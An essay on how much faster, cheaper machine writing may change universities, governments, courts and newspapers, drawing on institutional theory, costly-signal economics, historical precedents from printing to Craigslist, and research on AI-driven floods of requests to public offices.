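# Can universities, governments, courts and newspapers survive much faster thinking by machines, and what would change inside them?

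## What would it mean for an institution to survive?

Universities certify knowledge by testing students, granting degrees and vouching for research. Governments make and carry out public decisions, courts decide disputes, and newspapers report events. In all four, people do most of the work by reading, writing and analysing text. Their procedures, such as filing deadlines, rounds of review and marking schemes, developed when a competent page took someone an hour or an afternoon to write.

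Large language models, AI systems trained on text that can read, write and answer questions, have removed most of that cost. As of late 2026, they can summarise a long file or draft a formal letter in about a minute. The strongest can also work as agents, using tools and carrying out many steps with some independence, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use it.

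Suppose a city council has failed for a month to collect someone's rubbish. Writing a good complaint used to take an evening, because the resident had to find the rule, put the facts in order and get the tone right. Now the resident types two sentences into a chatbot and a minute later has a polished page that cites the relevant by-law, though the citation may be wrong. The council officer still needs ten minutes to read it and as many days as before to answer it. The resident and the officer are in a faster cognitive environment, meaning conditions in which reading, writing and analysis take far less time and money than an institution's procedures assume. The trouble comes more from this mismatch than from the speed. The officer can use a language model too, and then the change also affects the council's internal operation, meaning who reads, drafts, checks, decides and signs, and how long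 each step takes.

Forecasts of what much faster machine thinking will do to institutions range from smooth adaptation to ruin. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), predicts ruin. It is hard to choose between such forecasts without first defining survival.

### Institutions and organisations

Social scientists have long disagreed about what "institution" means. In *What Are Institutions?* (2006), the economist Geoffrey Hodgson sought general agreement by defining institutions as systems of "established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions". Language, money, law and table manners all qualify. He treats an organisation as a special kind of institution, with a boundary between members and outsiders, a principle that settles who is in charge, and a chain of command. The University of Bologna is an organisation, while the university,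 as a set of roles and expectations that people in many countries recognise, is an institution but not an organisation.

The economist Douglass North had more simply called institutions the rules of the game and organisations the players. Hodgson accepted this as a simplification for studying whole economies, but pointed out that a firm or a university also has rules and quarrels inside it. Both levels matter here because AI can disturb either without the other. For example, it can change what employers infer from a degree, which is a rule of the wider game, without changing who marks the examinations, which is a rule inside one university.

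An organisation can die while the institution survives. When a town's only newspaper goes bankrupt, newspapers as an institution may still be doing well elsewhere. The opposite can also happen and is harder to notice. Every university in a country could stay open while employers quietly stopped treating degrees as evidence of anything. An institution can also exist without any visible activity. Hodgson's example is the British monarchy, which does not vanish when the whole royal family is asleep, because its powers remain. But he adds that powers can lapse if nobody exercises them often enough.

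### Three tests and four outcomes

The easiest test of survival is whether the organisation still exists, with a budget, a staff and a name. A more demanding test is whether it still performs its function, the job it does for outsiders, such as whether graduates have the knowledge their degrees certify or courts settle disputes in time to be of use. A third test is whether people still rely on it, for example whether employers hire on the strength of a degree or the losing side obeys a judgment. Reliance depends partly on legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that an institution has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision.

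How well these four institutions do their jobs depends heavily on whether people rely on them. A degree certifies nothing if no employer believes it, however well its holder was taught, and a court's judgment doesn't settle a dispute if everyone ignores it. But people can go on trusting an institution out of habit for years after its work has worsened, so steady public confidence is weak evidence that the work is still good.

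Together the tests yield four outcomes, and each has happened to some institution without any help from AI.

| Outcome | Does the organisation last? | Does it still do its old job? | Do outsiders rely on it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes | The British House of Lords |
| Same name, new job | Yes | Only in part, or no | Yes, for something else | The YMCA |
| Hollowing out | Yes | Weakly, or others now do it | Less, or from habit | Monarchies that lost power to parliaments |
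| Closure | No | No, though others may take it up | No | The political institutions of the Soviet Union |

Three of these examples come from *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen. The House of Lords began to take shape in the thirteenth century, and by the early nineteenth it was a hereditary chamber at the centre of British politics. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one eventually removed most of the hereditary peers. The Lords is still the second chamber of Parliament and still debates and revises laws.

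The Young Men's Christian Association started with a mainly religious mission. As society grew more secular, new leaders gradually turned it into a general community organisation under the same name. Many monarchies were instead hollowed out, meaning that the organisation and its name lasted while its function weakened or passed to someone else. Kings and queens repeatedly failed to defend the old arrangements as parliaments gained strength, until many crowns were, in Mahoney and Thelen's word, "vestiges".

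In *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, Thelen (2009) gives the collapse of political institutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as an example of closure. People there still needed governing, and new states took on the job, so an organisation's function can outlast it.

These outcomes are harder to tell apart than a table suggests. Mahoney and Thelen use the House of Lords to show how small reforms add up to a fundamental transformation, since a stronghold of aristocratic interests became a defender of civil liberties. Someone who thinks its essential job was to protect landed privilege would classify it as "new job". Thelen reports a similar disagreement among scholars of German capitalism, where one camp sees mere adaptation in many of the changes that another camp sees as transformation. Anyone who claims that courts or universities are "adapting" to AI therefore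 has to say which function they have in mind.

### How a form can outlast its work

An organisation can go on for decades while its work drifts away from its stated purpose. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave an explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that later writers still use. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, programmes and official goals, from what its people actually do. They argued that many organisations adopt a formal structure because everyone around them believes a proper organisation has one, and not, as the usual theory held, because it coordinates work efficiently. A firm that sets up a safety department or a university that keeps a department of classics gains legitimacy, whether or not the department does much. Legitimacy brings money and protection, so the organisation can survive without being efficient.

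This applies more to some organisations than to others. An organisation has to perform well to survive if customers can easily judge its product. Survival depends more on looking the way people expect when the product is hard to judge, as it is for schools, research units and government offices. In the paper's example, an inspector can test a car and condemn it, but nobody can so easily discredit a high school graduate.

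Looking right and working well often conflict. Meyer and Rowan's examples include a bus company that must serve its required routes with or without passengers, and a university that hires a Nobel laureate for the prestige and gets less teaching for its money. Managers cope through what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the official structure but leave the real work to the discretion of professionals, whom they inspect as little as possible. As a result, Meyer and Rowan write, "Schools produce students, not learning." Outsiders such as accreditors and trustees cooperate by tending to take credentials at face value, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

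Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling harms society, and thought that mutual good faith might even draw out people's best efforts. Their paper illustrates its propositions but does not test them, and it ends by suggesting how others might. AI could plausibly make decoupling easier. A rule that two examiners read every thesis can stay in the handbook while one examiner and a language model do the reading, and nobody outside will see a difference. But AI could also make decoupling harder, because it depends on outsiders not looking closely, and machine reading makes close inspection easier. An employer who can test a graduate's knowledge in half an hour has less reason to accept the degree without checking.

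### How small changes add up

Meyer and Rowan explain how an institution's outer form persists. The standard source on how the inside changes is Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a study of rich democracies. Earlier scholars had mostly described institutions as stable for long periods and then remade in a crisis such as a war or a revolution. Streeck and Thelen separated the pace of change from its result. Institutions sometimes come through abrupt shocks largely unchanged, and gradual change sometimes replaces everything about them except the name.

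German apprenticeship is Thelen's example of slow change. An authoritarian government passed the founding law in 1897, partly to support independent craftsmen as a counterweight to a revolutionary workers' movement, and gave neither industry nor the unions a role in the system. By the late twentieth century the same system had become central to cooperation between employers and unions. Germany had gone through two world wars, foreign occupation and several changes of regime by then, but the most important revisions came in the quiet periods between them.

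Mahoney and Thelen sort such gradual change by what happens to the rules. Sometimes a rival set of rules simply displaces the old one, as markets have eaten into state control in China. The other routes leave the old rules standing:

- Layering adds new rules on top of old ones. Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones alongside, hoping that the balance would tip over time.
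- Drift leaves the rules alone while the world moves. Japan's ruling party declined to shift parliamentary seats towards the growing cities, so the votes of country people came to count for more.
- Conversion keeps the rules but puts them to a new purpose, as the leaders of the YMCA did.

Much faster thinking by machines could lead to layering, drift or conversion. A university that adds a spoken examination to the written essay is layering. A council that keeps its thirty-day limit for replies while the number of letters triples is drifting, though nobody there has decided to change anything. A newspaper that keeps its title but earns most of its money from conferences has undergone conversion.

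Mahoney and Thelen also try to predict which route an institution will take from whether defenders of the old order can block change and how much discretion people have in applying the rules. Strong defenders make layering and drift likely, while weak ones leave room for displacement and conversion. Courts seem well defended by constitutions and statutes, and public universities by tenured professors, so on this reasoning both should change much more by additions and neglect than by open replacement. A private newspaper is less well defended, since its owner can remake it in a year. These predictions are extrapolated from cases that had nothing to do with AI, and most of those cases unfolded over decades.

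### Effort as evidence

Drift does the most damage where an institution depends on assumptions that nobody wrote down. Mahoney and Thelen note that rules always rest on such assumptions, and that a shift in them can change an institution while its rules stay the same. Universities, governments, courts and newspapers, for example, all assumed that writing is hard.

Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. People believe it because it is hard to produce without having the quality it is meant to show. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. Suppose an interview is worth $50 to a job applicant, and a carefully tailored letter takes $20 worth of a capable applicant's time but $80 worth of a weak one's. Only the capable applicant writes the letter, so an employer can tell the two apart without knowing anything else about them. This works only while the value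 of the interview lies between the two costs. If a language model cuts the cost to $1 for both, both write letters, and the employer can no longer use them to tell the applicants apart.

Something close to this has happened in online hiring. Employers on the contract-work marketplace Freelancer.com were getting around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so any clue to quality was valuable. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that proposals written for the specific job worked there as a Spence-style signal of ability until language models disrupted it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better matched to the job posts, and the correlation between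 a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' past records instead, a sensible response that presumably hurts workers without one.

In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview about his research, the economist Bo Cowgill says AI makes signals of skill less informative under some conditions and more informative under others. If skilled people benefit much more from the tool than unskilled people do, the gap between their letters could widen.

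All four institutions have relied in much the same way on the effort that writing takes. A term paper was evidence that a student had read the books, and a long letter to a legislator was evidence that a voter cared. The labour of drafting a lawsuit discouraged people with trivial grievances, and newspaper editors could read every letter because few readers wrote one. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on the blog Schneier on Security, describes what happens when such a filter fails. Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many senders had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot. It later reopened with a screening method that its editors consider adequate.

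The old filter was never fair, though. Having to spend an evening writing a complaint deterred people with frivolous complaints, but also people with serious ones who had two jobs or poor English. Schneier and Sanders note that the rich could always hire a writer, and they welcome AI that gives everyone else the same help. They worry about fraud, such as a lobbyist sending hundreds of letters in the names of invented citizens. An institution that loses the effort filter has to find another way to tell serious complaints from frivolous ones, and the new way may be more or less fair than the old one.

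We can partly judge from precedent which of the four outcomes awaits universities, governments, courts and newspapers, because all four had to adapt when print, the telegraph, e-mail and the internet each made some kind of communication cheaper. The rest depends on what has been happening since 2022. Are public offices and courts overwhelmed by requests that now take little effort to write, or are they coping? How much of an official's or a judge's work can a machine do before people stop accepting the decision? Can a degree or a published paper still certify knowledge once AI can write both the essay and the article? Who will pay for reporting if readers get their news from a chatbot? Two harder questions underlie these. Does AI damage the expertise and trust that institutions depend on, and will the change be slow enough for gradual adjustment to work?

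## How did these institutions take in print, the telegraph, e-mail and the internet?

### Universities and the printed book

Masters at medieval universities taught largely by reading an authoritative text aloud, such as a book of Roman law, and explaining it passage by passage to students, most of whom could not afford a copy. The word "lecture" comes from the Latin for reading. Printing, which Johannes Gutenberg had working in Mainz by the 1450s, ended the shortage of books. The economist Dittmar (2019) found in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* that a book frequently cost a year's wages in 1460, and that by the middle of the next century it cost less than a day's.

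Printing made the books that professors read to their students less scarce, but professors' pay rose. Dittmar collected more than 8,000 yearly salaries from the payrolls of seven Italian universities. Before printing, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker. Afterwards he earned about twice as much, although skilled workers' pay advantage over labourers hardly changed. Professors of anatomy, astronomy, mathematics and other sciences gained most, and a professor's pay jumped after he published a scientific work. The share of courses on scientific subjects, which had been flat or falling, began to rise.

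He argues that printed books spread reputations. A scholar in Padua could become known across Europe, and universities and princes then bid for him. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the causal claim rests mostly on timing. Pay changed after the presses arrived, but before the Reformation or European contact with the Americas could have affected it. The change also reversed an earlier trend, since humanities teachers had been pulling ahead before printing. That makes a general rise in demand for learned men a less likely cause.

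The lecture also outlived its original purpose. In 1781, more than three centuries after Gutenberg, Samuel Johnson remarked that lectures had once been useful but were unnecessary now that everyone could read and books were so numerous. Universities still lecture. Students were evidently paying for more than the text, including explanation, a timetable, the company of other students and, above all, a degree. According to *Three Moments in the History of Universities*, scholars in cities such as Bologna had organised themselves by the end of the twelfth century because they shared a profession and wanted to limit competition in it and set criteria for mastering it. Printers could later sell law books to anybody, but the scholars' guild still decided who became a doctor of law.

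The economists Cutler and Glaeser (2026), in *How Have Universities Survived for Nearly a Millenium*, trace universities' survival to these guild origins. Universities still give their teachers remarkable autonomy, which attracts people who care about knowledge for its own sake and leaves them free to start things. Together with philanthropists, these people have reshaped the university in ways that firms rarely manage, and it has lasted by repeatedly changing what it offers. Cutler and Glaeser think the same autonomy explains why professors quarrel so much with the authorities, their employers and each other.

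This freedom is unusual, at least in America. Masten (2024) notes in *Faculty Privilege* that federal judges and other public employees have comparable job security but do not choose their colleagues democratically. It is less clear whether this freedom explains how universities have survived for nine centuries. In a post titled *News*, the blogger profmadison, who writes about law and governance, calls the economists' perspective siloed and centred on the United States, and doubts that their model generalises. The post also discusses an article by the law professors Daniel Hemel and David Pozen, who stress that final authority at American universities lies with outside trustees, not the faculty. The freedom that lets professors start a new subject also usually lets them block one.

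Universities expanded their science courses within a few decades of Gutenberg, but the way they examined students changed much more slowly. Cambridge developed its written examinations in the eighteenth century, and spoken disputations in Latin continued into the nineteenth. Some of the universities' work also moved elsewhere. Galileo left his chair at Padua to become court mathematician in Florence, and by the 1660s London and Paris had scientific academies independent of any university. In Dittmar's data, the share of scientific books in everyday languages instead of Latin rose from 1% to 60%, so readers could follow many of them without a university education. Universities still granted degrees, but they lost much of their control over who could take part in learned discussion.

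### Governments, the telegraph and the filing cabinet

For most of history an ambassador worked from instructions that were weeks or months old and had to guess what his government would want, and he could be badly wrong. On 16 June 1812 the British government announced that it would withdraw the trade restrictions Americans most resented. The United States Congress, with no way of knowing this, declared war two days later.

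A lasting telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1866, and a foreign minister could then consult or overrule his envoy within a day. In *Under the Wire* (2003), a study of the telegraph and diplomacy, the historian David Paull Nickles describes power moving from embassies to foreign ministries as a result. Some diplomats resented it. Sir Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador, complained of the "telegraphic demoralisation" of men who had once had to act for themselves and were now content to sit at the end of a wire.

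High prices at first limited the telegraph's effect on diplomacy. In November 1866 the American secretary of state, William Seward, sent a single coded telegram to Paris that cost nearly $20,000, a huge sum for a small department. Officials therefore kept most cables short and sent the detail by ship, so envoys still had plenty to interpret. Governments used the telegraph more freely only as rates fell.

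Speed worried people more than centralisation did. In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two envoys of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. The Atlantic cable had failed in 1858, so the news took nearly three weeks to reach London. Ministers drafted an angry reply, Prince Albert softened it, and the Americans released the envoys around Christmas. Several historians, including Nickles, think the delay gave tempers time to cool. In July 1914, by contrast, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum and then declared war on it by telegram.

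The telegraph removed a delay from diplomacy that nobody had designed. Governments had waited three weeks before answering an insult because messages took that long by ship, not because any rule required it. When messages began to travel faster, no foreign ministry had a procedure to replace the delay. The telegraph alone doesn't explain the First World War, though, because alliances and railway timetables for mobilisation also hurried everyone.

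The larger change inside government offices came from more ordinary equipment. *Control through Communication* (1989), management historian JoAnne Yates's study of American companies between 1850 and 1920, describes the old filing system. Clerks pressed copies of outgoing letters into bound books in order of date and stored incoming letters elsewhere. To follow one matter, somebody had to search several volumes or ask a colleague with a good memory. The typewriter, on sale from 1874, could make several copies at once with carbon paper. The vertical file, in use from the 1890s, let a clerk put every paper on a subject into one folder.

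Yates argues that firms reorganised their paperwork when they grew too large to run by conversation and when managers took up the idea that written systems, not individuals, should hold an organisation together. The machines alone did not bring about the change. Carbon paper, for example, had existed since early in the century with little effect on offices.

Government moved later. The US State Department kept its correspondence in volumes, arranged by post and date, until 1906, more than thirty years after the first commercial typewriters. It then tried numbered case files, and in 1910 adopted a classification by subject that it used until 1963. Once the department had folders, an official who had never met the people involved could pick up a case and decide it, and a superior could check what he had done. Experienced clerks lost standing because their memory mattered less. Copies also became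 so easy to make that paper multiplied, and in 1980 Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act to limit the forms that agencies sent to the public.

### Courts and the flood of e-mail

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. The federal courts set up the modern version in 1938, when companies' records were on paper and someone had usually decided that each one was worth keeping. In the 1990s, employees began to put in e-mails what they would once have said in person, and computers kept copies in several places without anyone deciding to save them.

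One employment case showed American lawyers how much e-mail could matter in a lawsuit. Laura Zubulake, an equities saleswoman, sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination. In a series of rulings that began in 2003, Judge Shira Scheindlin decided who should pay to recover e-mails from the bank's backup tapes. UBS employees had deleted some messages they should have kept, and the judge told the jury it could assume those messages would have hurt the bank. In 2005 the jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million. Companies then had a strong reason to keep everything, which increased the amount lawyers had to read in later cases.

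*Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study of large companies by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that review by lawyers took about 73 cents of every dollar spent on producing electronic documents in lawsuits. Keyword searches cost less but missed far more than lawyers realized. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers searched some 40,000 documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant ones, but they had found only about a fifth.

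Software-assisted review, also called predictive coding, was the courts' first real experience of handing reading to a machine. A lawyer who knows the case marks a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which patterns of words go with each mark and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance. Lawyers check some of its choices, correct any mistakes and run it again until corrections become rare. Then they check a random sample of the documents it rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

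Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) used results from a public research competition to compare software-assisted document review with lawyers and students reading everything. The software-assisted teams found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, against 59% for the human readers. About 85% of the documents the teams picked out were relevant, against 32% for the readers. The teams' reviewers had to look at only about 2% of the collection. One of the two software systems came from Cormack's own university, and both were among the competition's best, so an ordinary law firm could not count on doing as well. But the human readers' scores were surprisingly low, given that courts had long treated a lawyer's reading as the gold standard without measuring its accuracy.

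In 2012 Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved computer-assisted document review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a case with about three million e-mails. He accepted the software, without claiming it was perfect, because the lawyers would share their training documents with the other side and test the results by sampling, so opponents could object to particular choices.

The written rules changed at about the same pace. Amendments in 2006 added the term "electronically stored information" to the federal rules. Amendments in December 2015 limited discovery to material that is both relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". To judge proportionality, a court has to weigh factors such as the amount in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Proportionality had been in the rules since 1983, but lawyers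 and judges had made little use of it, and the 2015 amendment made it part of the definition of what a party may request.

Proportionality solved the courts' problem by letting them consider less evidence. Business groups welcomed this limit on discovery, but many civil-rights and plaintiffs' lawyers objected that it falls mostly on one side, because a worker who sues an employer has few documents and needs the employer's. Neither group has found it easy to prove its point since, because a dispute abandoned for lack of evidence looks much like one that had no merit.

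A larger possible loss is the trial. The sociologist of law Marc Galanter (2004) found that trials ended 11.5% of federal civil cases in 1962 and 1.8% in 2002. The cost of discovery gave parties a reason to settle before a judge heard the evidence. Most of the decline happened before people had e-mail, so e-mail cannot have started it, but it raised the cost of continuing a case. Courts were never in danger as organisations, but for most litigants their function had become managing the approach to a settlement.

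### Newspapers: the wire that helped and the website that hurt

When Samuel Morse opened a telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, some editors expected it to ruin newspapers. James Gordon Bennett of the *New York Herald* thought that papers which merely reported news would disappear, because the telegraph would always be first.

Telegraph companies had no reporters, printing presses or delivery boys, and telegrams were too expensive for households to buy their news that way. They were expensive for newspapers too, so in the late 1840s a group of New York papers began to share the cost, an arrangement that grew into the Associated Press. Menahem Blondheim tells the story in *News over the Wires* (1994). The association sold the same reports to papers all over the country, so a small-town editor could print a speech made in Congress the day before. Through its alliance with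 Western Union, the association came close to a national monopoly on fast news.

Sharing telegraph news through the Associated Press made newspapers dependent on one supplier. A paper outside the association was at a serious disadvantage, and members could keep local rivals out until 1945, when the Supreme Court ruled that the by-laws allowing this broke competition law. Many towns also got their national news in the same words. The telegraph was still good for newspapers as a business, because it made their existing means of getting words to readers every morning more valuable.

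Newspapers also survived radio in the 1920s and television in the 1950s (Seamans and Zhu, 2011, *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*), so by the 1990s it was reasonable to expect them to survive the internet too. Unlike radio and television, the internet threatened the income that paid for the news. In 2000 American papers took in $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers. Classified advertising, the small notices for jobs, flats and used cars, made up 40% of the advertising income, or about a third of income from both sources.

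Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, began in San Francisco in 1995 and from 2000 opened local versions in other places, 115 of them by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Nearly all the advertisements were free. Its spread gave economists something close to an ideal experiment. The internet as a whole changed many things at once, but Craigslist reached different counties in different years and carried no news or display advertising (the larger advertisements that shops place among the articles). It also chose new cities from users' requests and was not trying very hard to make a profit, so there is little reason to think it picked places where papers were already failing.

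Seamans and Zhu used a method called difference-in-differences. They grouped newspapers by whether they employed a classified-advertising manager, a sign that a paper depended on classified ads, and compared how each group's prices changed when Craigslist came to the county. Suppose that classified rates fell 30% at papers with such a manager and 10% at papers without one. Seamans and Zhu would attribute the extra 20 points to Craigslist, assuming that rates in the two groups would otherwise have moved together.

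NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* reports an estimated 20.7% drop in classified advertising rates after Craigslist arrived. Subscription prices rose by 3.3%, circulation fell by 4.4% and display advertising rates fell by 3.1%. Newspapers normally undercharge readers because each extra reader makes the advertising space worth more. When classified advertisers leave, each reader is worth less to the paper, so it raises the subscription price. Some readers then cancel, and display advertisers such as department stores pay less to reach those who remain.

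People who placed classified advertisements gained from this. The published version of the research, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, estimates that they saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007.

Researchers took longer to establish how Craigslist affected the journalism. Seamans and Zhu saw no change in content in their 2011 draft, but they inferred this from editors' job titles. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, by the economists Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), used the staff records of over 1,500 papers and the text of articles from more than 800. It too compared places before and after Craigslist arrived, and it controlled for the quality of local internet connections. The number of newspapers did not change significantly. Newspapers cut about 6% of the jobs in their records on average, and those that relied on classified notices cut 14%. The number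 of pages stayed the same, which suggests that the remaining staff each did more work.

Managers cut politics editors disproportionately and left sports and entertainment largely untouched. According to the 2021 draft, mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by around 30%. Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, a later account of the finished research, gives a figure of 12% for candidates in local congressional races. Djourelova and colleagues report in the published version that papers then lost readers, especially those interested in politics. The 2021 draft shows no sign that those readers got their news online instead. Election turnout did not change, but voters split their votes between parties less often and ideologically extreme candidates did better.

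Gregory Martin, one of the three economists, told Butts that most people do not choose to read about politics. They came across it because it was bundled with things they did want to read. Readers did not pay the full cost of political reporting. Employers advertising jobs and people advertising cars helped pay for it without knowing.

Most papers passed the easiest test of survival for that decade, since they stayed open under the same name. But they had become weaker at the part of their work that matters most to local government and earns the least. Craigslist was only part of the cause of what came later, because Google and Facebook also took much of the display advertising.

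### Why the university kept its students

For a while, it seemed that free online courses might do to universities what Craigslist had done to newspapers. In 2011 two computer scientists, Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig, put a Stanford course on artificial intelligence online, and about 160,000 people signed up. Thrun started a company to offer more courses, and in 2012 he predicted that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education.

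Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) studied all the online courses that Harvard and MIT ran on the platform edX from 2012 to 2018. In the last of those years, about 3% of people who registered finished the course. That figure is a little unfair to the courses, because signing up was free and about half of those who registered never opened the material. Among those who paid for a verified certificate, 46% finished. To earn more money, online-course companies turned to selling online degrees in partnership with universities. In 2014, for example, Georgia Tech began offering an online master's degree in computer science for about $7,000 in total, as a cheaper alternative to its existing degree.

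The internet made university lectures free without making them worse, much as printing had made texts cheaper after 1460. Students were still willing to pay for the degree and for somebody to keep them working. In most countries a government decides who may grant degrees, and in the United States federal student aid goes only to students at accredited institutions. A company could therefore copy the teaching, but it could not easily get its certificates accepted or its students' fees covered by aid. Newspapers had no comparable legal protection, and in a free country they should not, because a state that licenses newspapers can also close them.

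Courts and governments are even better protected. Taxes pay for most of what they do, and no start-up can issue a binding judgment or a passport. When communication became cheaper, they received more documents and had less time to think or could no longer look at everything, but they did not lose customers to a rival. Some of their work can still move to private bodies. Companies often write private arbitration into their contracts, partly to avoid the cost of discovery, and an arbitrator's award is nearly as binding as a court judgment.

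An institution was in most danger when its income came from something other than its main job, a rival could sell that thing by itself, and no law kept the rival out. All three were true of newspapers and their classified ads. Universities today are closer to this position than they look, because many use teaching fees to support research and small departments. They have been safe mainly because nobody has found a way to sell a credible degree without a university.

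### How far the precedents reach

People often cite a count by Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, as proof that universities can survive anything. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal* puts the count at 60 universities among the 75 Western institutions that have survived intact since before 1520. Another version has 70 among about 85. Universities are about four-fifths of the survivors in both, so the rough claim is probably sound.

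The university has survived very well as an institution, but a great many individual universities have not, and counting only the survivors hides this. *I.1. University foundations in Europe, 1400-1800* (Hotson, 2017) reports that only 32 of the around fifty universities founded by 1400 were still active in that year. Between 1793 and 1811, governments suppressed more than fifty of the roughly 143 universities that had been active in 1790, first in France and then across Napoleonic Europe. Eighteen of the 35 German universities disappeared in the revolutionary period.

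Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 because he wanted their land and their obedience, not because of any new technology. But printing may have made them easier to close, since they had lost the copying of books to printers and had fewer jobs that nobody else could do. Even the German abbot Johannes Trithemius, who wrote a treatise in praise of copying by hand in 1492, sent it to a printer. In *As history shows, universities must adapt to a changing world*, the essayist and former government adviser Mulgan (2026) names artificial intelligence, political hostility and inertia together as threats to the university, and this history suggests that a combination is more worrying than any one of them.

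The pace of past adjustment is also not very reassuring. Written examinations came about three centuries after the printing press, and subject files more than thirty years after the typewriter. The 2015 limit on discovery came some twenty years after e-mail became common in offices. Newspapers had roughly ten years between the spread of Craigslist and heavy cuts. Four histories, chosen because they are well documented, cannot establish a trend, but they give no reason to think that institutions get more time as technology improves. Institutions can sometimes move quickly. Many courts moved hearings to video within weeks in 2020, though the judge's work stayed much the same.

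The largest difference between these precedents and AI is that AI can do some of the reading, drafting and deciding that earlier technologies mostly left to people. The press copied what scholars had written, the telegraph carried what ministers had decided to say, and people still typed nearly every e-mail that mattered in a lawsuit. Each technology gave people more to read, explain and decide, so institutions hired more clerks, typists and junior lawyers. Only software-assisted review took over some of the reading. It sorted documents by relevance, but lawyers trained it, opponents could challenge it, and it did not draft documents or decide cases.

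That weakens the most encouraging precedent. The professors Dittmar studied grew richer when books became cheap because books could not answer students' questions, which made people who could more valuable. A language model can answer them at any hour for very little money. Its explanations may be worse than a good professor's, but most students in a lecture hall of three hundred would not get the professor's individual attention anyway.

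## What happens to public offices when requests cost almost nothing to write?

Most public offices let people complain, appeal or ask for documents free of charge and as often as they like. The effort involved has kept the numbers manageable, since many people give up along the way. Scholars call this effort administrative burden, and in 2015 Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey divided it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Someone who loses a disability payment has to find out that she can appeal and on what grounds, then fill in the form, collect medical letters and meet the deadline. She may also have to describe her illness again to an official who hasn't read her earlier accounts.

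AI can cut all three costs, according to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). A chatbot can explain the rules in plain words, compare them with her circumstances and draft the appeal. An agent that operates a web browser can fill in the form and attach the letters. Software that keeps the full case history can send the reminders, sparing her some of the frustration.

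Schmitz and colleagues expect requests to rise because people tend to file when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost of filing. Suppose an office refuses a woman a £300 payment, and an appeal has a one-in-five chance of success, so it is worth £60 on average. If appealing takes two evenings that she values at £80 in total, she lets the matter drop. If a chatbot cuts the cost to £5, she appeals. But at £5, even an appeal with a one-in-fifty chance is worth sending, so the office has to read more weak appeals as well as more good ones.

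Individuals are less calculating than this rule assumes, and shame or habit stops many from claiming money they could easily get. The rule works better for large groups. For example, reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, even though the app only made reports easier to send.

Chatbots also lead people to offices they had never thought of contacting. *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) reports a poll by the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces freedom of information, the public's right to ask for official records, in most of the UK. About 12% of people in the poll said they had made such a request because an AI prompted them to. That figure is probably too high, because 12% of British adults would be more than six million people, and central government received fewer than 100,000 requests in 2025. Councils, police forces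 and hospitals receive many more, but hardly millions. Some respondents may have counted any enquiry to a public office.

Some offices also set budgets that assume not everyone eligible will apply. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If AI helped most of the remaining eligible people to claim, the department would need more money as well as more staff.

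### Eighty-four suspected floods

Schmitz and colleagues use the term agentic flooding for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. To find examples, they had a language model with web search list services that might be affected in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from health and tax to public consultations. It produced 2,288 candidates. Other model runs gathered and criticised the evidence, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each case.

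A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make this particular service cheaper to use.
- An official or other good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, had publicly linked the change to AI.

Only 84 cases, in 11 of the countries, met all three criteria. They include objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, disability benefit claims in Brazil with AI-generated medical certificates, and lawsuits in German social courts. Officials blamed AI in 69% of the cases, and only outside sources did so in the rest. In 87%, the cause was people using a language model to write something legal-sounding, which they then sent in themselves. Requests became more numerous in 60% of the cases, more complex in 90%, and both in half.

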